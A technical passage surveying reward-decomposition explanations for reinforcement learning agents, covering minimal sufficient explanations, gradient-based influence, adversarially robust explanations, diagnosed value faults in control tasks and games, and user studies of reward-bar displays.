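Suppose a car brakes gently for a traffic light instead of keeping its speed, and the RDX is safety +4, comfort +1.5, fuel +1 and progress −5, so d is 5. Safety alone is less than d, but safety and comfort total 5.5, so they form MSX⁺ and fuel is left out. Without comfort, the remainder v is 4. The progress loss of 5 exceeds v, so progress forms MSX⁻. The explanation is that safety and comfort together outweigh the lost progress, and that the loss is large enough to make both of them necessary.

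Each advantage in the MSX is necessary within that set, but another one outside the set may be able to replace it. For example, if the fuel advantage were 1.2, safety and fuel would total 5.2, which is also enough. Juozapaitis and colleagues break such ties in favour of the larger sum, so the MSX would still contain comfort, even though the car would brake if comfort counted for nothing.

The sets also don't show how close the choice is. In state A of the driving example, MSX⁺ contains only safety and MSX⁻ contains only progress. Neither set would change if the safety advantage were 50 instead of 5.5, although the choice would no longer be close. The reversal factor k does show the difference. For progress, k is 1.1 when the safety advantage is 5.5 and 10 when it is 50.

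If an action is better on every objective, as in state B, Juozapaitis and colleagues treat both sets as empty. Checking for an empty MSX is therefore a quick way to test whether two actions are free of conflict. Their printed formula needs a special case to give an empty set, because it requires a set whose total is greater than d. When d is zero, the empty set's total is equal to d, not greater.

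How much the MSX shortens an explanation depends on the task. The fruit-gathering agent had nine components, so MSX⁺ could contain up to eight advantages. When Erwig and colleagues counted its size for every pair of actions under an optimal policy, one advantage was enough in the vast majority of cases. The task suits the method because each move brings the agent closer to a few particular fruits. An earlier version of the idea, from 2009, had to explain why an action was better than all the alternatives at once. This usually takes more reasons, because an action can beat each alternative on a different objective.

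### Influence on a continuous action

MacGlashan and colleagues note that RDX and MSX could work with their continuous-control agents, but they prefer a measure that needs no second action and is easy to average over many states. They start from a question about training. If the designer removed objective i from the reward and trained the best possible policy again, how far would its action in state s move? The answer is the optimal influence,

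I*_i(s) = ‖ π*(s) − π*_¬i(s) ‖

where π* is the optimal policy and π*_¬i is the optimal policy without objective i.

Computing this would take a separate training run for every objective. The researchers therefore make two approximations. First, they keep the current policy's component values and consider only its next improvement, so they remove w_i Q_i from the composite value and compare the best actions before and after. Second, they replace the search for the best action with one small step uphill. If ā is the action that the policy takes without randomness and η is the step size, the improved action is ā + η∇Q(s, ā) with every objective included, and ā + η∇Q_¬i(s, ā) with objective i removed. The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the action, so it has one entry per control. Subtracting one improved action from the other leaves

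I_i(s) = η ‖ ∇Q(s, ā) − ∇Q_¬i(s, ā) ‖

This formula simplifies further. Q_¬i is the composite value minus w_i Q_i, so the difference between the two gradients is just w_i∇Q_i, and

I_i(s) = η |w_i| ‖ ∇Q_i(s, ā) ‖

An objective's influence is the step size times the magnitude of its weight times the magnitude of its value's gradient. A program can compute this from one gradient per objective, without building a reduced composite value.

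In the short form, the other components affect I_i only by helping to determine the action ā at which the slope is measured. A strong competitor reduces a component's share of the total influence, not its influence. This contradicts the explanation MacGlashan and colleagues give in an illustration with three components, where they attribute one component's low influence to another that outweighs it.

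### Large values with no influence

A component can have a high value but no influence. Suppose a hopping robot receives 1 point for every step it stays upright. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that never falls can expect 100 points from this component, perhaps more than from any other. If the robot would stay upright after any small change to its joint torques, the value stays at 100, so its slope is zero and the component has no influence on the next adjustment. When the robot starts to topple, the value falls, but the component's influence rises sharply because small changes in torque can now affect whether the robot stays upright.

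The slope describes only how a value changes close to ā. A safety value can be flat for small changes in steering but drop sharply for slightly larger ones, where the car would leave the road. Its influence is then zero, even though safety is why the car doesn't steer much harder. An RDX between the current action and that sharper turn would show the drop in safety value.

The units of the controls also matter. If one control is a steering angle and the other a braking force, measuring the angle in degrees instead of radians divides the value's slope with respect to the angle by about 57. Rescaling every control to the same range, as the simulated robots do, reduces this problem but leaves open whether a full turn of the wheel should count as much as full braking.

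### Plotting influence over time

A component's fractional influence is its influence divided by the sum of all components' influences. These fractions add up to 1, and the step size η cancels. MacGlashan and colleagues plot them in two ways.

For a single episode, they plot each share at every time step. In one run of a two-legged robot on an obstacle course, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling, except at two moments. The first came when the robot was about to fall into a pit, and the forward reward became dominant again once the robot had regained its balance. After the second, the penalty for falling remained dominant, and the robot preferred to stand still since it could no longer advance.

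To show a whole training run, they average the shares over many states at each stage and plot them as stacked bands. The bottom band is the component with the most influence at the end of training. In Lunar Lander, the band for crashing starts wide and then narrows, which suggests that the agent first learns not to crash and then turns to other objectives.

If ā has the highest composite value and no control is at its limit, the composite slope there is zero. The components' weighted gradients then cancel, so none can be longer than the combined length of the others. Provided the list includes every component, no share can therefore exceed one half, and with only two objectives, each share is exactly one half unless both slopes are zero. A larger share shows that ā is not at such a maximum. The actor may not yet have adjusted to the critic, a control may have reached its limit, or the bonus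 for randomness may be keeping the actor away from the maximum.

### Adding direction

Influence measures only length, so it can't show whether two objectives push an action the same way. Suppose that increasing the throttle slightly from its current setting would raise the progress value at a rate of 10 and lower the safety value at the same rate. Each objective would have a share of one half, just as it would if more throttle raised both values at a rate of 10. But the two objectives' pushes on the throttle cancel in the first case, while in the second they both push it up.

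The cosine of the angle between the two weighted gradients distinguishes these cases. It is −1 when the gradients point in opposite directions, 0 when they point along unrelated controls or combinations of controls, and +1 when they point in the same direction. It is −1 in the first case and +1 in the second.

However, the cosine can be negative even when the conflict is minor. With two objectives, the slopes cancel at the best action, so their cosine is −1 unless both slopes are zero. Suppose progress is best at a throttle of 0.62 and safety at 0.60, and each loses 100 times the squared distance from its preferred setting. The best compromise is 0.61, where the slopes are +2 and −2, yet each objective loses only 0.01 points. The cosine shows that the objectives disagree, the lengths of the slopes show how quickly each objective's value changes with the action, and an RDX between their preferred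 settings shows how many points each would gain or lose.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, compare action gradients in a working system called COX-Q. One set of critics predicts future reward and another predicts future safety costs. During training, the agent tries actions that look promising, and the researchers want this exploration not to lead it deeper into danger. They measure how two gradients align with

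⟨g_i, g_j⟩ = g_iᵀ C g_j

where C is the covariance matrix of the policy, which describes how much the policy varies each control. A control that the policy hardly varies counts for little.

COX-Q finds a conflict only if a step along the combined gradient would lower the predicted reward or raise the predicted cost, which is a stricter test than a negative inner product between the two gradients. For example, suppose the policy varies two controls, steering and throttle, equally. Let the direction that raises reward be (3, 1), and the weighted direction that lowers cost be (−1, 2). Their inner product is −1, so they oppose each other slightly. But their sum is (2, 3), which has inner products of 9 and 4 with the two directions, so a step along it improves both objectives and COX-Q finds no conflict. With only one control, such a compromise is impossible, and opposing gradients always conflict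 unless they cancel exactly. If the policy hardly varied the steering, with a variance of 0.01 against 1 for the throttle, the variance-weighted inner product would be +1.97, and the two directions would no longer oppose each other.

COX-Q applies this test only in states where the predicted cost exceeds a limit, and it uses deliberately optimistic estimates of reward and cost. A designer could use the same test to explain a finished policy, but would have to apply it to ordinary component values in every state of interest.

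Gradients of the network's parameters can't replace this comparison, even when researchers sort them by state. In the balancing-robot study, Huang and colleagues froze the policy at three stages of training, grouped its experience by how far the robot tilted, and compared the gradients for balance and navigation in each group. At all three stages, the gradients opposed each other more often near the upright position than at larger tilts. This shows in which states the gradients conflict more often, but not which wheel torque either objective favours at a given moment. Munn and colleagues counted conflicts over entire training runs, which also gives no information about individual actions. Their averages ranged from 0.15 conflicting pairs of rewards for a quadcopter to 30.71 for a walking robot that also handles objects.

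### Comparing actions under a disturbance

Every measure so far assumes that the agent's chosen action takes effect, but some agents learn to expect interference. For these agents, an ordinary RDX may make an action that leaves room for error look worse than a riskier one, even though the agent has good reason to prefer the safer one. *RAISE* (2026) adapts the RDX and MSX to such agents.

The agent trains against an adversary. If the agent chooses action a and the adversary chooses a_A, the environment receives the mixture

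x_a = (1 − α) a + α a_A

with α = 0.1 in the experiments. The agent learns to maximize the composite value and the adversary to minimize it. Each objective has its own critic, and all the critics bootstrap on the same mixed action. For values stored in a table, the researchers prove that the sum of the components converges to the best value the agent can guarantee against the adversary. The proof doesn't cover the individual components, on which the explanations depend.

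To compare action a with an alternative b, the method keeps the adversary's action fixed and mixes it into both. It then divides each difference by the total size of all the differences:

Δ_c = [ Q_c(s, x_a) − Q_c(s, x_b) ] / Σ_k |Q_k(s, x_a) − Q_k(s, x_b)|

The absolute values of the entries therefore add up to 1. Without a disturbance, the driving example would give −0.48 for progress and +0.52 for safety in state A, and +0.6 and +0.4 in state B. A template sentence then gives the disturbance and the advantages that make up for the disadvantages, as in MSX⁺.

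Using the same disturbance for both actions makes the comparison even, but it can favour the wrong action. The adversary picks the push that most harms the agent's own action, which may not be the push that most harms the alternative. For example, a robot might be able to walk at a safe distance from a cliff or along its edge. If the agent's own action is to keep its distance, the worst push might be away from the cliff, which slows it slightly. The same push makes walking along the edge safer, so the risky path can have the higher value under that shared disturbance, even though a push towards the cliff would send the robot over. The comparison can therefore mislead even if every component value is exact.

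### Five decisions in Cliffworld

The researchers tested the method in a continuous version of Cliffworld, where forces move a point across a plane towards a goal between two cliffs. The agent loses 150 points for falling, gains 20 for reaching the goal, and receives a penalty at every step for the remaining distance. They trained a robust policy against the adversary and an ordinary policy without it, using DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, for the ordinary one. The ordinary policy travelled along the edge of the cliff, while the robust policy kept its distance.

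At five points on the two paths, they compared the robust policy's action with the ordinary policy's. They then repeated the comparison with the same critics but no disturbance on the current action:

| State | Differences under the disturbance | Explanation without the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Cliff +0.92, others negative or near zero | Unchanged |
| Halfway, ordinary path | Goal +0.66, cliff −0.27 | Unchanged |
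| Halfway, robust path | All positive | Main reason changes from goal to cliff |
| Near the goal, ordinary path | Goal +0.75, cliff −0.14 | None: every component favours the ordinary action |
| Near the goal, robust path | Cliff and goal positive, distance −0.04 | None: every component favours the ordinary action |

Ignoring the disturbance changed three of the five explanations. In the last two states it removed the conflict and left the robust action worse on every objective. A user who saw only that comparison would conclude the agent had made a mistake. This is good evidence that an explanation has to use the same criterion as the policy. It doesn't establish that the explanations under the disturbance are accurate, because the researchers didn't compare the component values with exact ones. Juozapaitis and colleagues did make that comparison in the original grid.

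The result halfway along the ordinary path is harder to interpret. The robot is close to the cliff there, yet the cliff component counts against the more cautious policy's action. The researchers suggest that the adversary was pushing the robot away from the cliff, which made reaching the goal the main concern, or that the estimates were poor because the robust policy had rarely been there in training. The first explanation raises the same difficulty as the example of the robot near the edge.

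A larger test covered a grid of positions near the cliff and the goal. The researchers kept the robust policy's horizontal force and replaced its vertical force with a full push down or up. Directly above the cliff, avoiding the cliff was the main reason for rejecting a downward push in 61.9 percent of the positions with an explanation, compared with 16.7 percent for an upward push. Above the goal, reaching the goal was the main reason for rejecting an upward push in every such position. These results match what a person would expect from the map.

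### When there is no explanation

Along paths with varying amounts of random movement, the robust action had a lower total value than the ordinary one in 35 to 45 percent of states. No set of advantages could justify the robust action in these states, so *RAISE* reports "none" as the explanation. The researchers regard most of these cases as ties. In 70 to 85 percent of them, the differences between the two actions added up to no more than 5 percent of the total size of the robust action's component values.

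That leaves roughly 5 to 14 percent of all visited states in which the critics rated the other action higher by more than this margin. The threshold may also hide some real differences, because components that are large but nearly equal for both actions inflate the total. In state A of the driving example, the differences add up to 10.5 and the values for slowing add up to 5, so the two actions are far from tied. Adding a constant 300 points for staying on the road would not change the choice, but it would reduce the differences to 3.4 percent of the total, and the test would count the state as a tie.

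### A hopping robot with twice the mass

The second case study used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with three motorized joints. Its reward has components for moving forward, staying upright and limiting control effort. The researchers doubled the robot's mass after training. The ordinary policy fell, while the robust one kept its balance. From five different starts, they compared the two policies' actions just before the ordinary policy's fall:

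| Component | Mean difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Staying upright | +0.78 | 0.14 |
| Control effort | −0.04 | 0.25 |
| Moving forward | Near zero | 0.003 |

In one of these states, the robust policy's joint commands were (−0.98, 0.99, −1.0) and the ordinary policy's were (−0.63, −0.49, −1.0). The adversary pushed every joint by +1. After mixing, the commands became about (−0.78, 0.99, −0.80) for the robust policy and (−0.47, −0.34, −0.80) for the ordinary one. The policies differed mainly in the second joint, which they turned in opposite directions. In the explanation, staying upright was the reason for the robust policy's choice.

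The researchers describe the result as a trade-off in which the robot spends more energy to avoid falling. The evidence that it spends more energy is weak. The standard deviation for control effort is six times the mean, so the robust action probably used less effort in some of the five states. The advantage in staying upright is much more consistent, but that figure comes from critics trained on a robot of normal mass, so it measures how much the action would help a lighter robot in the same position.

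The split did not noticeably weaken the robust policy. Across 121 combinations of mass and friction in each of three simulated robots, it scored about as well as an earlier robust method with a single critic, and better than ordinary DDPG. The researchers used the same combinations to choose which saved version of each policy to report, so all the scores are somewhat inflated. Training the adversary also adds time. With three components in Hopper, the method took about 1.9 times as long as a split critic without an adversary.

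## Conflicts found in control tasks and games

When component values disagree about an action, either the objectives really conflict in that state or at least one of the values is wrong. A designer can respond to a real conflict by changing the weights, but correcting a wrong value requires better inputs or a better learning rule, and changing the weights may only hide the error. Some large systems use split critics, such as *DriveZero* (2026), Xiaomi's driving system, whose critic has one output per reward term. The diagnoses below come from much smaller simulated tasks, where researchers could trace a strange value to its cause.

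### Standing still or walking

The reward in Bipedal Walker Hardcore, an obstacle course for a two-legged robot, has four components: forward progress, a penalty for falling, a penalty for control effort, and a shaping reward for keeping the head steady. Early in training, the robot can settle into standing still. A low score alone doesn't show whether it has failed to learn to walk or has learned to avoid walking.

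MacGlashan and colleagues found two signs that the robot had learned not to try to make progress. Early in training, the falling penalty influenced the robot's actions far more than the progress reward did, and this reversed as the robot improved. The critic also predicted a value near zero for progress, which was accurate because the robot made almost no progress and in many episodes didn't move.

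Standing still can be the better choice for a robot that hasn't learned to walk well. Suppose, as an invented example, that trying to walk gains the robot 2 points of progress on average, but it falls half the time and loses 100 points with each fall. Walking is then worth 2 − 50 = −48, and standing is worth 0. Both component values are accurate and they favour different actions, so this is a true action conflict. The conflict exists only because the robot walks badly. A robot that rarely fell would do better by walking, but this one won't learn to walk well while it stands still.

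The researchers fixed this by starting training with a weight of 0.01 on falling and gradually raising it to 1. At a weight of 0.01, walking in the example is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is more than standing is worth. With a split critic, changing the weight changes only the sum that guides the actor, whereas a critic with a single output would have to relearn its values after every change.

Over ten trials, robots trained with the changing weight made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 training updates than robots trained with a constant weight. The progress reward also had the larger influence from early in training, as intended. However, the comparison measures only forward progress, which the changing weight favours, and not how often the robots fell during the same period or whether they ended up walking better. SAC-D eventually learns a good policy for this course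 with the weight fixed at 1, so the demonstrated benefit is faster early progress.

Anyone who wants to reuse the schedule should check its printed formula, which is

w_fall(t) = tanh(0.0004 × (t − 100))

after a warm-up of 100 updates. MacGlashan and colleagues report that the weight comes close to 1 after a million updates. If t counts single updates, the formula passes 0.99 after only about 6,700. It also gives a warm-up weight of about 0.000004 instead of 0.01, because it applies the minimum of 0.01 inside the tanh function. The rise would take roughly the stated time if t counted updates in hundreds, but the paper doesn't say that it does.

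The same conflict can return in a trained robot. In the episode described earlier, it returned first near a pit and then at an obstacle that stopped the robot. A designer would want the first shift towards the falling penalty, since a robot about to fall should prioritize balance. For the second shift, the researchers suggest that more exploration might help if the obstacle is passable, but they didn't test this, and the plot shows only one run.

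### Shaping rewards near the landing pad

In Lunar Lander, an agent can score well despite a different kind of imbalance. Juozapaitis and colleagues examined why their drQ agent, which landed consistently, preferred firing the main engine to doing nothing in a state near the landing pad. They expected the crash component to explain the preference, because the penalty for crashing is 100 points. Instead, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted mainly of two shaping rewards, for low velocity and for closeness to the pad. They report that this was generally true at other decision points, although they show only one.

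MacGlashan and colleagues averaged influence over ten trials and found that the shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity still had a large share of it at the end of training. The reward for landing had almost no influence at the start, and several other components never had much. The two teams used different algorithms, controls (a choice of four engine commands in one study, continuous thrust in the other) and measures, so the dominance of shaping probably comes from the task's reward rather than a peculiarity of one agent.

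Both teams treat the result as a warning, because the designer wants a safe landing and added the shaping rewards only to help the agent learn. But a small difference in the crash component doesn't mean the agent gives crashes no weight. A skilled agent that does nothing for one step can fire its engine a moment later, so the idle step might raise the chance of a crash by only 0.2 percentage points, which changes the crash component by 0.2 points, whereas it changes the velocity reward immediately.

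The velocity and crash components may well favour the same action, because slowing down near the ground improves the velocity reward and also helps to avoid a crash, so this is not clearly a conflict either. A designer could test whether shaping distorts the landings by reducing its weight late in training and comparing the results, but neither team reports doing so.

### Saving fuel until the crash

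The HRA agent that Juozapaitis and colleagues trained on the same task either flew up and out of the frame or tipped over and fell. Just before one crash, the agent preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine. According to the differences in component value, this preference came from the fuel cost, the velocity penalty and the penalty for an unstable angle. The researchers conclude that the agent was ending its flight early to avoid further penalties.

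Fuel and safety do conflict here, since firing the engine burns fuel but can prevent a crash. The mistake comes from HRA's learning rule, which estimates each component's value as if the agent will go on to take the best actions for that component alone. The fuel estimate is therefore based on the engine staying off from now on, while the crash estimate is based on the agent doing whatever best prevents a crash, including firing the engine on the next step.

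Suppose that firing carries a fuel penalty of 0.3 points and the craft could still be saved one step later. The crash component is then the same for both actions, so doing nothing has a total value 0.3 higher. The same comparison recurs at every step until it's too late for firing to save the craft.

Reducing the weight on fuel wouldn't help in this example, though a designer who took the explanation at face value might try it. The crash values are tied, so any positive fuel cost makes waiting the better choice. Changing the learning rule does help, since the drQ and SARSA agents learned to land with the same fuel cost. The paper omits the learning curves for this task and doesn't report how many times each agent was trained, and the explanation of the crash comes from a single state.

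### Penalties with positive values

The HRA agent's values had a second fault. Some components that could only bring penalties, such as the one for high velocity, had very large positive values, even though penalties cannot add up to a gain. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, the optimizer that trained the networks. Adam adjusts its step sizes during training, and early on this could push a penalty's predicted value slightly above zero. Later updates used that value in their targets, and the error grew.

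HRA's learning rule probably makes this worse, because it takes a separate maximum for each component, and each maximum tends to select the action with the largest positive error. A composite value would hide the problem, because a total that includes a landing bonus can correctly be positive. The researchers present the discovery as a benefit of splitting the value, but they don't report a fix.

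MacGlashan and colleagues encountered a milder version and did repair it. Once their agent had learned to land, its predicted crash value drifted back and forth across zero. The true value for a craft that almost never crashes is just below zero, so small errors easily end up on the wrong side. The researchers limited the training target to

y_crash = min(0, r_crash + γ Q_crash(s', a'))

and added a loss that penalizes any positive prediction. The first change stops the critic from learning towards an impossible value, and the second pushes existing positive predictions back down.

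In repeated trials, only the constrained predictions stayed negative, but the constraint did not change how well the agent flew. The researchers used a replay buffer of 20,000 steps instead of the usual million because the fault was most pronounced at that size, so the published curves overstate how serious it is in normal training.

The repair still matters for finding conflicts. If the predicted crash value is +0.5 for one action and −0.5 for another, the first action looks 1 point safer, even though both true values may be almost zero. But a sign constraint rules out only positive crash values, so a prediction of −20 would pass even if the true value were −1.

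### A reward with no visible countdown

Another fault in Lunar Lander came from what the agent could observe. MacGlashan and colleagues compared each component's predictions with the discounted rewards that followed, and the two generally matched well. Near the end of a flight, however, every prediction stopped changing. This was correct for most components, which had no more reward to contribute, but the actual return for landing kept rising.

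The simulator gave the landing reward only many steps after touchdown. In between, the craft was motionless and its observations didn't change. With a discount factor of 0.99, a landing reward of 100 points is worth about 67 when it is 40 steps away and 99 when it is one step away. An agent that receives identical observations at both moments must predict the same value for both.

The researchers added an input that counts the steps since the craft stopped moving. To test it, they recorded 2,000 flights by an agent trained without the new input. They used these flights to train two new networks to predict the landing return, one with the new input and one without, and compared them on 200 further successful landings. Over the last 25 steps, the results were:

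| Inputs | Typical error (root mean square) | Correlation with the true return |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.61 | 0.521 |
| With the time since stopping | 1.05 | 0.996 |

The new input clearly fixed the prediction. The test doesn't show whether it would improve the landings, because all the flights came from an agent without it. An improvement seems unlikely, since the agent has few important decisions left once the craft is at rest on the pad.

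No objectives were in conflict here, and the researchers could have noticed the error without the split, because the composite value should also have gone flat while the total return kept rising. But the composite value would not have shown which reward was responsible. The landing component led the researchers to look at what the simulator did after touchdown.

### Predicted harm to allies

Component values can also suggest a conflict that the finished policy never faces. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a simple strategy game for a user study. Each turn, the agent must attack an object in one of the map's four quadrants. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged. When it destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

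The reward has six components: damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns and cities. Each component has its own neural network. The agent trained with decomposed SARSA for 30,000 games, by which time it played well. It appeared never to attack an ally unless it had no other option.

The component values, however, often predicted large damage to allies even for attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues traced this to exploration. By the end of training, the agent still chose its target at random 10 percent of the time, and some of those attacks hit allies. SARSA included this harm in its value estimates, as it did with the falls in the cliff-edge example, even though the finished agent doesn't attack at random.

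A rough calculation shows how large the error can be. If every future map has an ally in one of its four quadrants, a random choice hits the ally a quarter of the time, so the agent attacks it by accident on 2.5 percent of turns. If each such attack loses 100 points, the average loss is 2.5 points per turn. With the game's discount factor of 0.9, all later turns together count as much as nine immediate ones, so the predicted harm is about 22 points even when the current attack is on an enemy.

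This error is larger for attacks that leave the agent in good health, because they give it more future turns and each turn adds to the predicted harm. Anderson and colleagues describe the agent as "paranoid" about extending its life. Surviving longer appears to mean damaging more enemies but also harming more allies, although the predicted harm to allies is largely a product of training. This false prediction could lead the agent to choose an attack that shortens its life.

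Some of the predicted harm may be real, because a map that contains only allies forces the agent to attack one. The researchers didn't separate this from the effect of exploration. They could have done so by running the trained agent without random moves and comparing the actual damage to allies with the prediction, as MacGlashan and colleagues did for landing.

They don't report a fix either, though the obvious one would be to learn the values with drQ. The finding comes from one trained agent, and the size of the error will vary between tasks. In Cliffworld, SARSA's component values were close to the exact ones even though the agent explored at the same rate.

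### Mirror images in air combat

In *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat*, Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues (2024) looked for weaknesses across whole regions of a task instead of in single states. One of their earlier agents had performed unevenly in dogfights that began from symmetrical positions. To find out why such agents behave this way, they built a simpler, two-dimensional simulation. The agent controls one aircraft and has nine actions: speeding up, slowing down, turning left or right, combinations of these, and doing nothing.

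The reward has three components. Aim measures how directly the agent's aircraft points at its opponent. Position measures how well it is placed behind the opponent, and distance rewards a suitable range for an attack. Aim and position each have a weight of 0.4, and distance has a weight of 0.2.

The researchers divided the possible situations into four tactical regions, and divided each region again by whether the two aircraft point to the left or the right of the line between them. In every part, they calculated each component's average share of the total value for the chosen action. With the aircraft 2,000 metres apart, one of the four left-right combinations gave these results:

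| Region | Situation | Largest component |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | The agent points towards the opponent, outside the head-on region | Aim |
| Head-on | The two aircraft point almost directly at each other | Aim |
| Defensive | The opponent points towards the agent, which points away | Aim |
| Neutral | Both aircraft point away from each other | Position |

Saldiran and colleagues question two of these results. In the defensive region, a human pilot might care more about getting behind the opponent than about pointing at it. In the neutral region, where neither side has an advantage, the agent's emphasis on position suggests it is less aggressive than they expected.

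Neither result shows what decided the agent's actions, because a component may make up a large share of the value and still be equal for every action. In one snapshot from the study, with the opponent in front of the agent and within firing range, each component had almost the same value for all nine actions. The researchers had expected a clear penalty for speeding up and turning right, which would have put the agent in front of its opponent. Averaging the differences in component values between the best two actions would have better shown the agent's priorities in each region.

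The comparison between left and right is much stronger evidence. If a situation is mirrored, so that every left turn becomes a right turn, the aircraft handle the same and the rewards don't change. An optimal agent's component values should therefore be the same in both versions, apart from arbitrary choices between equally good actions. In the neutral region, position was the largest component in two mirrored cases, but the shares differed. These differences shrank as the distance between the aircraft fell from 2,000 to 500 metres. They show that some of the learned values are wrong, even though nobody has calculated the correct ones.

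The errors also changed how the agent flew. The researchers ran two simulations from mirrored starting positions, against an opponent that flew in a straight line. In the first, the agent turned sharply left, accelerated and closed in. In the second, it turned right but failed to approach.

Twenty seconds into the second run, the component values showed an action conflict. Slowing down had the highest total value, mainly because of position, while the distance component favoured speeding up and turning left. Saldiran and colleagues regard slowing down as a fault in the policy because the opponent was already far away. The first run supports this conclusion, since an agent that had learned the task properly would have closed in from both sides. The conflict alone wouldn't justify it, because giving up some distance for a better position can be sensible.

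In a third simulation, the same agent controlled both aircraft from equally good starting positions, and one kept the advantage better than the other. All three simulations are single runs of one trained agent. The averages cover many more states but come from the same agent, so another training run might produce different weaknesses or none.

The researchers suspect that the random starting positions gave the agent unbalanced experience during training, but they didn't retrain it to check. They could do so by adding a mirrored copy of every recorded step to the training data, which would give the agent equal experience of both sides. If the differences remained, something else must be causing them, such as the network or the way it was trained.

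## Whether people understand the split values

The researchers who traced these faults had mostly built the agents themselves, so they knew the rewards and learning rules. Most people who have to decide whether to rely on an agent know neither. In several studies, researchers showed such people a bar chart of the component values, with one bar per objective, and tested what they learned. The bars generally helped people say what an agent was trying to achieve, but helped them less reliably to predict its next action. None of the studies asked anyone to spot an action conflict.

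### Fourteen decisions in a strategy game

Anderson and colleagues used the strategy-game agent whose values exaggerated future harm to its allies. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, leaving out computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Most of them (97) had played at least ten hours of similar games. In a two-hour lab session, each person followed the agent through the same 14 decisions in one of four conditions, with 30 to 32 people in each:

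| Condition | What participants saw after each decision |
|---|---|
| Control | The agent's action and its effect on the game |
| Saliency | The same, plus saliency maps |
| Rewards | The same as control, plus reward bars for all four possible attacks |
| Everything | Saliency maps and reward bars |

A saliency map shows which parts of the input most affect a network's output. To make one, the system changed one property of an object, such as its health or whether it was a friend or an enemy, and recalculated the component value. The more the value changed, the brighter the object appeared. The screen had 24 bars, one for each of the six components of each of the four possible attacks. Each bar had five saliency maps, so the Everything group could consult 120 maps for a single decision.

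At each decision, participants first predicted which object the agent would attack and gave their reasons. They then saw its choice and the explanation. After the last decision, they described in their own words how the agent made its choices.

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives the full scoring scheme for these descriptions. A description earned 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies rather than allies, and prefers large, healthy targets. Finer observations added 5 or 10 points, and errors subtracted between 2 and 15. Two researchers separately coded a fifth of the descriptions and agreed about 90 percent of the time. One of them then coded the rest.

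The main comparisons were:

| Comparison of description scores | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Everything against control | 8.37 | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw reward bars against everyone who didn't | 6.45 | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who didn't | 3.00 | 0.086 |

p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The published variances imply that the Everything group scored about 23 points higher than the control group, or roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation.

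Only the combination of reward bars and saliency maps significantly beat the control condition. The pooled comparison between people who saw reward bars and people who didn't is still a reasonable test of the bars, because about half of each group also saw saliency maps. It implies a gain of nearly half a standard deviation, which groups of about 30 would often be too small to detect.

Some of that gain may come from how the researchers introduced the bars. They told participants that the bars showed the AI's prediction of its future score, and the scoring scheme gave 25 points for stating that the agent maximizes its score. Of the people who saw the bars, 36 (58 percent) stated this, compared with 10 (16 percent) of those who didn't see them. That difference alone would put the first group about 10 points ahead on average. Knowing the agent's goal is part of understanding the agent, but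 participants could have learned the goal without comparing any values.

### Who noticed the exaggerated fear

Only eight of the 124 participants noticed that the agent predicted harm without good reason. All eight were among the half of participants who had seen the reward bars, which would happen by chance about once in 300 times. The researchers picked this result from 18 kinds of remark, so chance is a little more plausible than that figure suggests, but the bars very probably revealed a fault that participants couldn't see in the agent's behaviour.

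The bars didn't expose it to most people. The other 54 participants who saw them never mentioned it. The highest-scoring description came from someone in the Everything group who had worked out a trade-off. The agent attacked the largest enemy base partly to take more damage, because a shorter life would give it fewer chances to harm its allies.

Saliency maps seemed to help people make a different observation, that the agent became reckless when close to death. Ten of the 15 people who noticed this had seen the maps, but that split could easily arise by chance.

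The bars may also have made up for inexperience. In the control group, people who had played similar games tended to write better descriptions (a correlation of 0.44). Among those who saw only the bars, the correlation was −0.02. Each group had only about 30 people, so these figures are rough.

Participants who saw the bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps, by about half a standard deviation. The Everything group ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, even though participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the rest.

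### Describing an agent and predicting it

Describing an agent well requires knowing its general rules, but predicting its action means applying those rules to one state, where the size of each advantage matters as well as its direction. In the open-road example, someone might correctly describe the car as weighing progress against safety without knowing that a 5.5-point gain in safety outweighs a 5-point loss of progress. Someone can also predict actions correctly without knowing the rewards, by using a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy."

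Participants also had to predict each attack before they saw its bars, so they couldn't add up the bars and pick the highest total. The prediction task tested what they had learned from earlier decisions. No group became more accurate as the session went on.

Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The results varied widely from one decision to the next:

| Decisions | Result |
|---|---|
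| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75 percent of the control group was right without any explanation |
| 6, 9 and 11 | The control group was the most accurate and the Everything group the least |
| 10 and 12 | No group did better than guessing |
| 3, 4 and 7 | Both groups with reward bars did better than both groups without them |

At decision 6, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. One control participant predicted this for that reason, while some people in the Everything group tried to combine all the factors they had seen and predicted wrongly. At decision 10, everyone who had seen only the reward bars predicted wrongly. The agent's own health may have determined its choice, and the bars don't show which inputs affect a value.

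Only decisions 3, 4 and 7 included an enemy tank. The agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy, but many participants expected it to attack the tank to protect an ally. None of the six reward components rewarded damage to tanks, and participants who had seen the bars were more likely to reason that destroying a fort would earn more. This is the study's best evidence that bars help people anticipate a trade-off, but 77 percent of all participants were still wrong about decision 4.

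The bars also changed how people made their predictions. Participants with only the bars imagined what the next explanation would look like at an average of 3.5 of the 14 decisions, compared with 1.0 for those with only saliency maps. They mentioned the current state of the game at 9.1 decisions, compared with 11.6 for the control group. This didn't clearly make them more accurate. One of the two groups with bars was the most accurate at five decisions, and the group with only saliency maps was the most accurate at five.

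### Priorities on the highway and in Pac-Man

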